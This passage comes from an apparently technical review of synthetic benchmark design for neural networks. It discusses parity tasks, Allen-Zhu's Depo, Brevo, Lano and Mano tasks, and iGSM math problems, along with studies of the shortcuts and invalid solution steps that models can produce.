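| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5,412 |

Compared with the wait for three bits, the wait is 1.37 times as long for four bits and 1.19 times as long for five. Dong concludes that only the number of missing parts matters. The summed task would not have allowed this comparison, because networks trained on sums of three, four and five terms all learned the same two-token shortcut.

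The evidence is weaker than the small ratios suggest. The 95% intervals for the three medians all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the true waits could differ severalfold. The number of distractors also varies. In a five-place window, a three-bit parity leaves two distractors, a four-bit parity leaves one and a five-bit parity leaves none. Extra distractors slow learning in Dong's own window experiment, so the waits could be similar because having fewer distractors offsets the slowdown from a larger computation. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of distractors would separate the two effects.

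### Removing one identity at a time

Parity over fresh bits is too narrow a task for many purposes. Designers who need a richer task can instead remove particular algebraic identities, but a network may still find other shortcuts.

| Design choice | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers out of the input | Recurrences between written answers, such as $s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1}$ | Overlapping windows share terms, and a network may compute and store earlier answers itself |
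| Use operations that don't commute | Counting how often each operation occurs | Partial answers, such as whether a shuffle is even or odd |
| Use a non-solvable group | Breaking the task into layers of counters | Combining steps in pairs; training may also stay at chance |
| Train on every possible input | Identities that hold only on part of the input space, such as $x_0x_1 = x_0 + x_1 - 1$ | Identities that hold everywhere, and memorisation |
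| Give symbols new meanings in each sequence | Answers that the network has stored in its parameters | Copying earlier facts from the same sequence |
| Train on the intermediate steps | Rules that produce only the final answer, such as counting minus signs | The written steps and the answer may come from separate computations |

Some of these choices conflict with other aims. A designer can train on all 32,768 strings of 15 bits, but then has no unseen strings for a test. Strings of 100 bits are far too numerous to cover, and a random sample will contain almost none with very few or very many 1s. A designer who keeps answers out of the input cannot study recurrences in which each term feeds into the next.

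### Allen-Zhu's architecture tasks

The five tasks that Allen-Zhu published in 2025 for comparing architectures combine several of these precautions. They exclude simple copying and require the network to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

In the Depo task, the network reads a list of arrows that join nodes into a single cycle, and has to name the node $k$ steps after a given one. Allen-Zhu shuffles the arrows because if they appeared in order, the answer would always be $k$ arrows further along (wrapping around to the start of the list if necessary), and the network could copy it by position.

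A cycle still allows an algebraic shortcut, because going all the way round returns to the starting node. In a cycle of three nodes, for example, seven steps reduce to one. Short cycles like this occur in training, but the tests use only the longest cycles, with at least 75 nodes and at most 16 steps, so this shortcut never helps there. The network can still combine arrows repeatedly in pairs, which covers eight steps in three rounds. A high score at $k = 8$ therefore shows that the network can follow eight arrows, but not that it follows them one at a time.

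Another task, Brevo, presents a graph of dependencies and asks for everything that a chosen node depends on, in an order that respects the dependencies. The nodes get new random names in every graph. Allen-Zhu limits each node to four incoming and four outgoing arrows, because the graphs would otherwise become too shallow. The generator picks the node to ask about at random from the last quarter of its order instead of simply using the last node, because the correct answer for the last node could be a list of all the nodes.

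Lano addresses the local patterns that helped short-range networks on the Long Range Arena. The network has to produce sentences that follow a grammar with only three symbols. Allen-Zhu chose the rules so that several of them can produce the same short stretch of symbols, and the network needs the wider sentence to tell which one applies.

The arithmetic task, Mano, combines numbers from 0 to 22 by addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, which allows an easy shortcut. If one factor is 0, the network can ignore the other, even when the other is a long expression. The product of two random numbers is 0 in 8.5% of cases, about twice as often as any other result. The shortcut matters little for a network that scores 95%, but it could make a weak network look as if it had learned some multiplication. Leaving 0 out of the operands would help only partly, because sums and differences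 can still produce it.

Allen-Zhu also mixes easy and hard instances. Training on one-step and two-step questions rewards a network for partial progress towards eight-step ones. This avoids much of the delay in Dong's task without giving the network a different rule to learn, though learning times then depend on the mix of examples as well as on the target. These precautions are reasonable, but Allen-Zhu gives no proof like Dong's, and the paper leaves out an analysis of how the networks solve the tasks.

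### iGSM

Allen-Zhu and three co-authors introduced iGSM in 2024 to study how language models solve school mathematics. Its generator writes word problems in which some quantities depend on others. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the number of organs in the marsh, modulo 23. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with $21 + 18 = 39$ organs, which is 16 modulo 23. The answer is $21 \times 16 = 336$, which is 14 modulo 23.

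The sentences appear in random order, sometimes mixed with irrelevant ones, and training includes a written solution with only the necessary steps. The harder version has at least 90 trillion solution templates. Allen-Zhu and co-authors assign some templates to training and others to testing, so a network can't score well by memorising templates. This split does not rule out shortcuts, however, because a rule that works for every template also works for the test templates.

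One such rule is to always answer 0. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that this rule scores about 15%, compared with the 4.3% expected if all 23 answers were equally common. In a variant with arithmetic modulo 5, it scores about 32%. Both scores are above chance because a zero anywhere in a chain of products makes the final answer 0.

#### Where the question points

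Every training question in iGSM asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, on which nothing else depends, so computing what the question needs is the same as computing everything on the way to the end. The networks wrote solutions with almost no unnecessary steps, and Allen-Zhu and co-authors took this as evidence of planning.

To separate the two rules, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity, as the original study had also done. For problems built with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the text had more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities in these solutions led to the quantity originally asked about, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of those available.

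Puduppully and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the short solutions reflect how the generator poses its questions. More than 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps, whereas a network that always worked towards the end point would usually have included some. The tendency to work towards the end point affects some answers, but the network mostly responds to the question. Asking about varied quantities during training would remove the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

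#### Steps that don't support the answer

Puduppully and colleagues also tested how much the written steps constrain the network. They trained one model on solutions that belonged to other problems. It learned to write irrelevant steps and still gave the right answer to 82% of new problems in the training range. A model that wrote no steps at all scored 88%. Most of these problems are short enough to solve without writing anything down, so the average hides how much the steps matter on longer ones:

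| Training solutions | All problems in the training range | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Steps from other problems | 82% | 20% | 17% |
| No steps | 88% | 25% | 18% |

At 20 operations, the last two models do little better than always answering 0.

A model trained only on correct steps can still write invalid ones. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. At 23 operations, well beyond the training range, the share was 31.6%. About half of those solutions had errors visible in the text itself, mostly text that the checker couldn't parse. Nearly all the others used the wrong quantity in some step.

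However, the checker is strict. In the manatee problem, it rejects a solution that adds 18 to the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands. The problem states that these two numbers are equal, so the substitution is valid whatever their values. A designer who trains a network on intermediate steps therefore has to decide whether to count such substitutions as errors.

### Is a task without shortcuts realistic?

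Natural data is full of cheap regularities. A task without any may therefore measure a kind of learning that rarely happens in practice.

Dong's results partly support this objection. In language models trained on ordinary text, Dong estimates that each additional part of a mechanism multiplies its formation time by 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the method, compared with at least 11 in the parity task. The comparison is loose because the parts are attention heads in the language models and input bits in the parity task. Dong's explanation is that many parts of a real mechanism are useful by themselves, so a model learns them early and has little left to learn jointly. In a parity task, learning only some of the parts brings no early reward.

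Allen-Zhu's large training runs also suggest that ordinary text gives little practice in combining facts without written steps. In one test, the model is given the birth years of three people and, for each, the name of someone else born in the same year. It then has to say when one of these other people was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. After training on a trillion tokens, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

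Allen-Zhu treats this as a reason to use synthetic tasks. If every model is guessing, a benchmark can't show which design would learn the skill faster, whereas a synthetic task can supply enough examples for the differences to appear. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. Results on the synthetic tasks suggested that transformers would learn multi-step questions faster than recurrent designs with linear state updates, but the large runs could not confirm this because no model of either kind learned to answer such questions reliably. Predictions from synthetic tasks have held up well for retrieving a stated fact and for several design changes, but they remain untested for the skill that most resembles a shortcut-free task.

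GPT-6 Astra's results on multi-hop questions show that much larger models learn to chain facts without written steps. Testing the prediction would require comparing models that capable with different architectures but the same training data.

The absence of shortcuts is useful for measuring how hard it is to combine $K$ pieces of information, even if that situation is rare. But a designer who wants to predict what a network will learn from ordinary text needs shortcuts in known proportions. The query-parity task would contain one if the generator set one distractor equal to the answer in 90% of queries and left it random in the rest. Copying that bit would then be right 95% of the time. Comparing learning times and accuracy on the remaining 10% of queries with those in the original task would measure the effect of a single shortcut of known strength.
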